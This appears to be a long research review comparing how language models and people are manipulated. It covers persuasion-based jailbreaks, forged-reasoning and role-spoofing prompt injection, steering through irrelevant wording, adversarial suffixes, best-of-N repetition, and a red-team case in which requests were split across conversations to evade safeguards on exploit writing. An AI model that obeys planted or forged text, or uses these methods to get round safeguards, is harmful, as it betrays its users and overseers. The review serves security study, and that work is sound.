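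The effect is less dependable than these figures suggest. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* reports that studies have not consistently replicated it, and that it requires that people feel free to refuse the first request and have no outside reason to accept it. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* adds that the technique fails when the same person makes both requests.

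The models received both requests from the same user, one straight after the other. Their largest effect therefore appeared in a situation where the human effect is supposed to disappear, which suggests a different cause. The obvious candidate is the example set by the first exchange, which left a question about making a chemical and a complete answer in the context. The second question followed the same form, so the model could have continued the pattern, as it does in a many-shot attack.

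People in Palo Alto could not have done this so easily. A different researcher made the second request two weeks after the first, and signing a petition about California's scenery gives no pattern to follow for putting up a road-safety sign. Their behaviour fits the idea that agreeing to one request changes how people see themselves or the person asking.

A similar experiment could separate the two explanations for models. The user could first get the model to do a small favour unrelated to chemistry, or to agree to help without giving an answer, like the women who agreed to a survey but never took it. If compliance still rose sharply, consistency would be a plausible explanation. If it rose only after a complete answer about a similar chemical, the pattern would matter more. Vaid's experiments with AI agents already offer a hint, because the agents copied an accepted cheat at least as often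 when it appeared to be a teammate's as when it appeared to be their own, which is hard to explain by self-consistency.

### When the persuasion changes who is asking

Unity had the next largest effect. Knowledge at Wharton reports one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with the steroid 6% of the time when the request came from an unknown woman and 66% of the time when it came from "your sister".

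A person might reasonably treat these requests differently. People usually know their sister's character and can guess why she is asking, which they can't do with a stranger. A distinguished chemist probably has a laboratory and could find the method without help. In these two conditions, the persuasive prompt therefore changes relevant facts as well as the social pressure.

But these facts were true only within a story. Both versions cast the model as a chemistry student, and the same unknown user typed them. The scientist in the published example for authority is Marie Curie, who died in 1934, so the model had no reason to treat her as the user. The model apparently judged the request by the standards of the scene, which is the weakness that role-play attacks exploit. The restaurant managers, by contrast, believed that they were talking to a policeman.

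Liking, reciprocity and scarcity are cleaner tests of social pressure because, in the published examples, they neither changed who was asking nor added an answer for the model to imitate. A compliment or a deadline also doesn't make a drug recipe any safer. Liking and reciprocity each raised compliance by 7 percentage points, and scarcity raised it by 9. With 9,000 conversations in each condition, these increases are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are much smaller than the headline figure of 16 points.

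### Why social cues might work on a model

Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they suggest two causes. The first is the text used in pre-training. In books and online conversations, people often defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to predict such text will learn that agreement often follows these cues. The second is human feedback in post-training. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer polite and cooperative ones, so their ratings may also teach it to give in to social pressure.

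One informal observation fits the first cause. The researchers told Dolan, without giving figures, that a model was more likely to do something if they said a survey of people had recommended it, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following an AI.

The effect persisted when the models reasoned before answering, which the researchers take as a sign that it lies below the level of explicit reasoning. A more direct test would give the same prompts to a model before and after training on human feedback. If the training made the model more responsive to compliments and favours, that would support the second cause. The models' ability to spot flattery may also come from human writing, in which many people express distrust of it.

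### Different models yield to different appeals

If models had simply absorbed a common human psychology, we might expect similar appeals to work on all of them. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between models by training a small language model to attack others in conversations of up to five turns. Before each message, the attacker assessed how its target had responded to the previous one and chose one of 40 persuasion techniques. The researchers rewarded it for succeeding, with a larger reward for succeeding early.

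The targets were four small open-weight models, all old by the standards of 2026. On average, the attacker succeeded on 87.3% of requests. The techniques that worked best varied:

| Target | Techniques that worked best | Techniques that did little |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logical appeal (53%), storytelling (38%) | Shared values (2%), affirmation (0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Storytelling (63%), logical appeal (47%), evidence (34%) | — |
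| Gemma 2 9B | Storytelling (47%) | — |
| Mistral 7B | The widest range of techniques | — |

Techniques based on commitment and relationships, including foot-in-the-door, made a noticeable difference only on Mistral. In conversations where the attacker had not yet succeeded, only 7.8% of messages using these techniques jailbroke Mistral, compared with at most 2.5% for the other models.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the models may have psychological profiles, with Llama as a "rationalist" and Mistral as "broadly persuadable", but they call this a conjecture. The attacker chose its own techniques, so it may have used some mainly on harder requests. It never used 13 of the 40, including reciprocity, so the study didn't test them. A fair comparison would assign the techniques at random and at the same point in a conversation.

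It is also unclear how much of the attack's success came from persuasion. A rival method trained over whole conversations, but without a list of persuasion techniques, succeeded on 86.2% of requests, about one percentage point less than this attack. Most of the successful attacks worked with the first message, before the attacker had any reply to adapt to. Storytelling, which worked well on several models, is closer to the fictional framing of a role-play attack than to any of Cialdini's principles.

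Models also differ in how easily an argument changes their stated beliefs. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models up to four messages arguing for a false answer to a yes-or-no question. After each message they asked the question again separately, because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer. GPT-4o mini abandoned a correct answer on 16% of general-knowledge questions and 57% of medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did so on more than 95% of both, usually after one message.

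The same social cue could have opposite effects on different models. When Huang and colleagues presented the persuader as an authority, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 68% of its correct answers to general-knowledge questions, up from 55%, while Mistral 7B gave up 73%, down from 91%. Politeness can lower people's resistance, but it made all six models harder to persuade about whether a social media post was hateful, though the polite versions may also have weakened the arguments.

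Extra training on examples of successful persuasion increased resistance much more in some models than in others. Mistral's resistance rose from 35.7% to 79.3%, and GPT-4o mini's reached 98.6%, but the Llama models' resistance stayed below 14%.

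## Mistaken source: text that a model takes for its own reasoning

When a persuader gives a model reasons to comply, the model can evaluate them as someone else's claims. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies an attack that avoids this scrutiny. The attacker writes an argument for complying in the style of the model's own reasoning, and the model often acts on it as if it had already reached that conclusion.

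### One stream with labels

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model receives this reasoning in one continuous stream of text with the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any web pages it has opened, even though a chat window shows some of these in separate boxes. Labels mark where each part begins and its role, such as user, reasoning or tool (for outside material like a web page). Software adds the labels, and users normally can't insert genuine ones.

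The labels are meant to determine how much authority each part has. Developers train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and to treat web pages as information, not instructions. Reasoning gets special trust because a model would gain little from it if it had to recheck every conclusion before using it. Ye and colleagues argue that models do not reliably follow the labels and infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

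### Absurd arguments in the right style

The team tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025 (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5). Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates of 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others. It also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies (GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2).

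Some of the forged passages gave ridiculous grounds for complying, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. These worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. Since the quality of the argument made almost no difference, the attack probably did not work by persuasion.

When another model reworded the passages to remove the typical style of model reasoning but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the clipped sentence structure cut it to 26%. Replacing a single common two-word phrase cut it to 42%, although a human reader would hardly notice the change.

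### Measuring the perceived source

Success rates alone cannot show that a model mistakes the source, because the model might identify the passage as the user's and comply anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore built probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's activations.

Ordinary conversations would have made poor training material. In them, reasoning has both the reasoning label and the reasoning style, so a probe could learn to detect either. The team instead took neutral passages from the web and put identical copies of each under five different labels. Because the words were the same, only the label could explain a difference in activations, and the probe had to learn the trace that the label leaves. For each token, it then gives a score:

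reasoning score = P(reasoning label | activations at that token)

The team applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average, and everything else scored 5% or less. The reasoning still scored 83% when the team removed all the labels, and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. The probe was trained only on the effect of labels but also responded to style, so the two apparently produce the same internal signal. When they conflicted, style had more effect than the label. Text written by users kept a high "user" score, 76% to 88%, even under the tool label in all four models the team tested this way.

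Forged reasoning scored 79% on average, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%, while the reworded passages scored 29%. When 626 attempts were sorted by score, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

The figures combine the original and reworded passages, so the rise may mainly reflect a difference between the two kinds. In an online discussion, Ye, who posts as charlescye, acknowledged that rewording changes many things at once and that the score predicts success poorly among passages in the same style.

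In a second, cleaner experiment, the team ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, hiding the same command in web pages and varying only the text around it, which sometimes stated that the command came from the user. Success rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest. After controlling for the role the surrounding text claimed, a score ten points higher was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. Ye argues that anything able to raise both the score and the success rate in this design must be part of how the model perceives roles. That is reasonable, but a direct test would change the internal signal and check whether compliance changed. Ye reports that early attempts at this looked promising but did not hold up.

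Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. For failed attacks the figures were 63% and 76%, so the score tracked success on both models, though only slightly on Gemma. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task did better, at 95% on Qwen and 89% on Gemma for successful attacks.

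### Newer models and possible fixes

In a write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading commercial models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that sounds unlike their own, without getting better at identifying its source. They consider this a poor solution because if a model stops relying on its reasoning, people can learn less about its behaviour by reading it.

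Impersonating the user still works on newer models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) planted requests in material that models read while doing office tasks, imitating the wording and layout of a user's message. Some of the requests were plainly malicious and a model might refuse them from anyone, so the researchers had the real user make the same requests as a control.

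| Model | Complied with the real user | Complied with the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of the four models obeyed the planted text about as often as they obeyed the user. The test favored the attacker because the software did not alter any characters in the planted text. Under more restrictive formats, GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 still complied with planted requests 83% to 87% as often as with real ones.

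Edelman and colleagues also found that style only partly explains the mistake. They asked models whether a passage had come from a tool, using a misleading style in some conversations and a misleading layout in others. Style alone hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but a misleading layout did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style. A model could avoid both errors by looking back to the last genuine marker, which outsiders cannot forge. But in ordinary training data, the style, layout and marker all indicate the same source, so a model can rely on any of them without being wrong.

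Extra training fixed only the error it targeted. Both kinds of cue had completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B. After training against misleading style, it resisted that cue but remained vulnerable to most false layouts. Training against false layouts gave no protection against misleading style. A detector worked better. The software that runs a model always has a record of where each passage came from, so it can flag a passage when a probe indicates that the model has attributed it to a different source. In tests, such probes separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, though they can't catch attacks that involve no impersonation.

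### Human errors about source

Source monitoring in people also relies on indirect signs. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that a memory does not usually come with a label naming its source, so people judge the source from the memory's qualities and from what else they know. A memory of a real event tends to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings than a memory of something imagined. Someone who remembers talking to a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined the conversation.

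This resembles what the probes suggest about models, and it leads to similar mistakes. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives a trivial example: someone tells a joke to the person they heard it from. In cryptomnesia, which Johnson and colleagues also discuss, a person mistakes someone else's idea for a new one of their own. An internalised false confession involves a more serious error of the same kind.

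People can also accept a choice as theirs when it was not. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike.

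The participants explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had really made. Some praised features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that participants noticed the substitution but were too polite to say so.

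A later experiment does less to rule out that suspicion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers, then showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They reported only 9% of 200 swaps, yet nine people who had reported none could describe the trick afterwards. People also notice more when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites, participants detected a third to a half of the reversals.

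Wu gave 15 language models a similar test by calmly telling them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Most did much better than people, but the task was easier for them because their first reply was still in the context. People had to remember their choice while holding what looked like proof that they were wrong. When the models' first reply gave only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost never accepted the claim.

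*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when the researchers showed it as the model's own, but not when they attributed it to another model. Labels of authorship therefore have some influence when nothing contradicts them.

### Separate channels

The human errors in these experiments are all about the past, either where a memory came from or which face a person picked a few seconds ago. People seldom mistake a stranger's sentence for their own thought while they are hearing it, because it arrives through the ears, in another person's voice and from a particular place. Hypnosis can produce roughly the opposite error, in which a person's own movement seems to happen by itself.

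A language model has no such separation. Apart from what its weights contain, everything it can use is in the context, and it processes a sentence the same way whether it wrote or received it. If someone alters the record of what it wrote, it has no other memory to check it against. The mistake can also happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one.

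A fairer human comparison might be someone reading a long transcript with faint speaker labels, who could easily attribute a line to the wrong person. But that reader would still have private thoughts not on the page. If they found a line that permitted a crime because of the colour of someone's shirt, they would probably not conclude that they had written it, and they would have good reason to reject it even if they had.

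Human errors may last longer than a model's, however. Forged reasoning stops influencing a model once the text is no longer in its context. Wu cites experiments in which swapping faces influenced people's later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

Some researchers are trying to give models something closer to separate channels. Edelman and colleagues cite designs that add a signal to every token to mark its source, or that process each role in its own stream. These designs have increased resistance to prompt injection, but their developers did not test them against text that imitates the labels. If separate streams stopped that attack too, it would be good evidence that models are so much easier to fool about who is speaking because they lack separate channels.

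## Irrelevant wording: control by cues that carry no message

Wording can change a model's answer without giving it any reason to change, whereas forged reasoning at least contains an argument for complying, however absurd. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put a six-sentence story about a woman's morning walk before an unrelated moral question, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered "no" with a probability of 94%. After they reworded the six sentences without changing their meaning, it answered "yes" with a probability of 99.93%. Another rewording cut the probability of "yes" to about one in four million.

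### How small effects add up

Boix-Adsera and Tessler built their prompts from interchangeable parts. Some prompts had ten slots for animal names, and others had twenty sentences, each available in ten paraphrases. They also varied the typos in a story and the entries in a technical record, such as the time and region of a request. Every prompt ended with the question about harm, a question about whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7, or a question about whether it was conscious.

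They tested 16 models that answered without written reasoning. For every pairing of a type of cue with a question, they gave each model 12,000 random versions of the prompt and recorded the log-odds of its two possible answers. They then fitted a formula that simply adds up the cues:

log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁(*s*₁) + *β*₂(*s*₂) + … + *β*_L(*s*_L)

*β*₀ is the starting point, *L* is the number of places to fill, and *s*₁ is whatever fills the first place, such as "walrus". *β*₁(*s*₁) is the score, positive or negative, for putting that word there.

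Suppose a model is equally likely to give either answer, so its log-odds are 0, and each cue adds 0.5.

| Cues | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |

The cues in ordinary text usually point in both directions and mostly cancel out. If each of ten cues is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 0.5, all ten will raise them in only one version out of 1,024. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used the scores to look for such extreme versions. They tested the 100 versions with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest, then kept the most extreme from each group. The gap between those two versions averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random versions.

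The formula fitted well for something so simple, with a median R² (the share of the variation in log-odds it explained) of about 0.75, though it did worse on typos. In a separate test on one small model, the individual effects of ten animals explained 87% of the variation, and adding the effects of pairs of animals raised this to 97%.

Some cues had larger effects, however. In the story about the walk, the log-odds rose from about −2.8 to 7.3, or 1.7 per sentence. A single cue of that size would raise a probability of 50% to 84%.

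### Some cues carry a little meaning

Some of the supposedly irrelevant cues had an obvious connection to the question. The list of animals that made one model most willing to cause harm included wasps, rats and vipers, while the list that made it least willing included penguins and red pandas. Lists with chimpanzees and dolphins made models more likely to call themselves conscious. When the model was asked whether it preferred 5 or 7, a field in the technical record that contained the number 5 could account for much of the effect.

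Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that several models may have learned the same weak association between each cue and one of the answers. Consistent with this, prompts they optimised on one model usually pushed others in the same direction, especially models from the same family. The transfer was statistically reliable for animals and for some paraphrases and technical records, but not for typos, which have the least meaning to share. Typos still steered the model on which the researchers measured them, so shared associations do not explain all of the steering.

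### Models that reason first

Written reasoning did not prevent the effect. The researchers could not read the log-odds of commercial reasoning models, so they estimated them from thousands of sampled answers. They then tested the best prompts on 100 new answers each.

| Model | Cue | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | It is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | It prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
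| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | Causing the one harm is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Causing the one harm is not right | 8% | 76% |

These cases are atypical. For the first three models, the researchers chose questions that the model already answered both ways, because measuring a model that nearly always gave the same answer would have taken many more samples.

All the questions were harmless and had two acceptable answers, so the study shows that cues can steer a model's choice, but not that they can overcome a refusal. A firm refusal also starts much further from even odds. If a model complies with a request once in a million tries, its log-odds of complying are about −13.8, and ten cues that each added 0.5 would raise its compliance rate only to 0.015%. A shift as large as the one in the story about the walk would raise it to about 2%. But Boix-Adsera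 and Tessler did not test whether cues add up in the same way against refusal training.

The name "model hypnosis" is also a loose analogy. A hypnotist's suggestion works through its meaning, whereas a reworded sentence about a path through the trees suggests no answer to the question that follows.

### Strings of nonsense

Meaningless text has defeated refusals in the past. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automatic search to find strings of characters that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The same string could work on many requests, and some strings also worked on models whose weights the researchers could not inspect.

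Such strings now transfer poorly between companies' models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers tuned strings on a small Qwen model to make AI agents obey planted instructions. The strings worked in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on other Qwen models, but under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They are also easy to spot, whereas a paraphrased story is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

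### Priming people with words

Psychologists once thought that people were open to similar influence. In social priming, an experimenter exposes people to a word or image that seems unrelated to what they do next, and looks for a change in their behaviour. In a 1996 experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. In another, people did 13% better on a trivia quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans.

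Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect the opposite. This time participants walked more slowly, but only when the experimenter expected them to. Orne had guarded against the influence of such expectations in the acid experiments by not knowing which participants were simulating hypnosis.

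*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 priming results. It measured effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

| Who ran the replication | Succeeded | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A team with at least one original author | 12 of 18 | 0.40 |
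| An independent team | 0 of 52 | 0.002 |

The original authors may understand better how to produce the effects, or they may have influenced the results as Doyen's experimenters did. A large meta-analysis from 2023 concluded that priming is real, even after correcting for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction can reliably repair a badly biased set of published studies. The independent replications are better evidence because they don't depend on such corrections.

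### Nudges

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default, that leaves the other options open. Many nudges give people information or save them effort, so they are likely to steer people more than irrelevant cues would.

A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 publications put the average effect of nudges at *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data, correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The average fell to 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Nudges that provided information had no average effect, while those that changed the structure of the choice averaged 0.12 to 0.23. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*,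 used a different correction and estimated the average at −0.01.

Some nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, points out that both corrections assume effects spread symmetrically around the average. This assumption implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. If nudges rarely backfire, the true average is higher. Even under the corrections, the nudges that push people in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44.

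Two American "nudge units", which test nudges for public agencies, kept records of all their trials, so their evidence needs no such correction. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes an analysis of these records by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up of the promoted option by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Nudges can therefore work, but their effect is usually small. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, their success also depends on whether people already wanted the option, which makes nudges a poor way to get people to act against their own wishes.

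### Images altered to fool machines

Researchers have also tested people and machines with the same meaningless cues. A program can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people still see a cat, while an image-recognition network classifies it as a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed the photographs to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. As a control, they used photographs with the same alteration added upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

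People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. A later analysis put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (*d* = 0.66). To check that the alteration did more than degrade the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images with no correct answer, such as an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and asked whether they had seen a cat or a dog. More than half the time, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured. With unlimited time, people could generally still identify the altered photographs correctly.

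Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The smallest alteration changed each colour value by at most 2 levels on a scale of 256. In one experiment with 389 people, participants chose the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was small (*d* of about 0.2) but statistically reliable. A network not used to create the images selected that version 85.3% of the time.

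The alteration shifted people's log-odds by about 0.08 and the network's by about 1.76, or 22 times as much. Some of the difference may come from people who were not paying attention, but Veerabadran and colleagues think differences between human and machine vision matter more.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. People had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Such guesses are less likely to explain the 52%, because the participants answered two different questions about each pair, such as which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck, and their choices changed with the question.

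### Thousands of trials on one person

The human experiments may be an unfair comparison, because nobody has searched for cues that work on a single person as thoroughly as Boix-Adsera and Tessler did for their models. Priming researchers typically guess which cue will work, try it once on each participant and compare group averages. If a word pushes half the participants towards "yes" and the other half equally towards "no", the average effect is zero even though the word affected everyone.

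An experimenter would need about 5,000 trials on one person to have an 80% chance of detecting a cue that moves that person's choices from 50% to 52%. For a model that answers without written reasoning, one run gives the exact probability of each choice. A person would also get tired, remember earlier trials and start to guess the purpose of the experiment, while a model can begin every trial in the same state.

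Some small effects appear when psychologists test the same person many times. For instance, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse". Replication Index notes that repeated-measures experiments of this kind replicate well, unlike social priming. Mac Giolla and colleagues did not count experiments that compared each person with themselves, so the failed replications do not rule out steering by cues chosen for one individual.

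No one has searched thoroughly for such cues in people, but that is not evidence that a search would succeed. Many of the models' cues also worked on other models. If people shared cues in the same way, an experimenter could find them by testing many people a few times each instead of one person thousands of times. The image experiments avoided the need for so many trials by searching on machines and then testing the results on people, and they found only slight shifts. If shifts of 0.08 added up in people as cues do in models, which neither team tested, it would take about 60 of them to move someone from 50% to 99.3%.

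## What repeated attempts, identical copies and missing memory add

A person would remember thousands of trials, whereas a language model can start each one afresh. Some of the difference between models and people may therefore come from the attacker's position rather than the mind under attack. In 2024 the software engineer Steve Newman gave four such reasons for models' gullibility. An attacker can probe a model without limit, and the model does not learn from being tricked. Every copy of a model is identical, so a trick that works on one should work on the rest. Models also had little practice with tricksters, while people deal with liars from childhood.

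The lack of practice has changed most since then. Developers now train models on attacks, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thinks this makes the attacks much harder. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of planted instructions. An attacker had a 5.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. Neither model had extra safeguards, so the improvement was in the model itself.

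### The arithmetic of repetition

A trick that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500.

For the same reason, a long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Willison discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed, and warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, but an equally skilled one might too. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about one in 2,000. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

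Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average across 100 requests. If it has a 1% chance on every request, 500 attempts at each will get answers to nearly all of them, but if it always works on one request and never on the other 99, the same number of attempts will get an answer to only one.

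Repeating an attempt also helps only if something changes between tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this change has to come from random variation in the prompt, the model or its defences. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it again achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who makes independent attempts.

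### How success grows in practice

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repetition on models of that time. Their program made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests, and sent new versions of each until the model complied or the program reached 10,000 attempts. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand. When asked each plain request once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them. It complied with 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

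If every request had been equally difficult, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% after 1,000. The actual rate rose much more slowly and roughly followed a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

*N* is the number of attempts, *a* sets the starting height and *b* sets how fast the left side falls towards zero, where every request succeeds. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rates after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. It also notes that averaging over requests with different success rates can alone produce such a curve, so the shape may depend more on the mix of requests than on how a model comes to comply.

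None of the altered prompts was reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

In prompt-injection tests on later models, the success rate also rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Anthropic's system cards. The tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

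| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | About 1.5% |

A more extreme case appears in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, the probability of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion. They all failed in nine of the 40 scenarios, which shows how uneven the chances can be. A filter had diverted most of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the result is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

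Later attempts also tend to add fewer successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used an attacker that revised its prompt after each failure. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and few came after the third.

### A fixed target and a learning attacker

A model's weights stay fixed between updates, so an attacker can improve against an unchanged target. The security company Gray Swan built the automated attacker used in Anthropic's programming tests. The attacker's first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. In both tests the older model handled some requests, but the new attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 directly.

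Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its model, and each attempt increases the risk that someone will notice them.

Identical copies make practice more valuable, because an attacker can develop a trick on one copy and use it on another. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes that, once it works, compromises every AI agent that summarises it. This probably overstates the effect, since the same prompt can succeed once and then fail, but at the 20% rate that Hughes and colleagues found for repeated prompts, the email would still compromise about 200 agents. Different versions of a model can share weaknesses too. Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 in a web browser still succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 when it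 had no extra safeguards.

Attackers can also exploit a model's lack of memory between conversations. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to attack known software flaws. In ten sessions they divided the work into requests that each looked harmless, and in at least one they spread these across separate conversations. The requests did not reveal the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that did. Four of the ten sessions produced a working attack, each with help from a weaker model. A programmer who had written all the pieces might have recognised what they were for, although an attacker could also divide the work among several programmers.

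### Why some scam messages are obviously false

Human attackers usually repeat their attempts on many people, as the strip-search caller did in more than 70 known calls. This changes which tricks are worth using. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it. In one online collection, 51% of such emails said the money was in Nigeria, a country many people already associated with this fraud. A less notorious country would presumably have attracted more replies.

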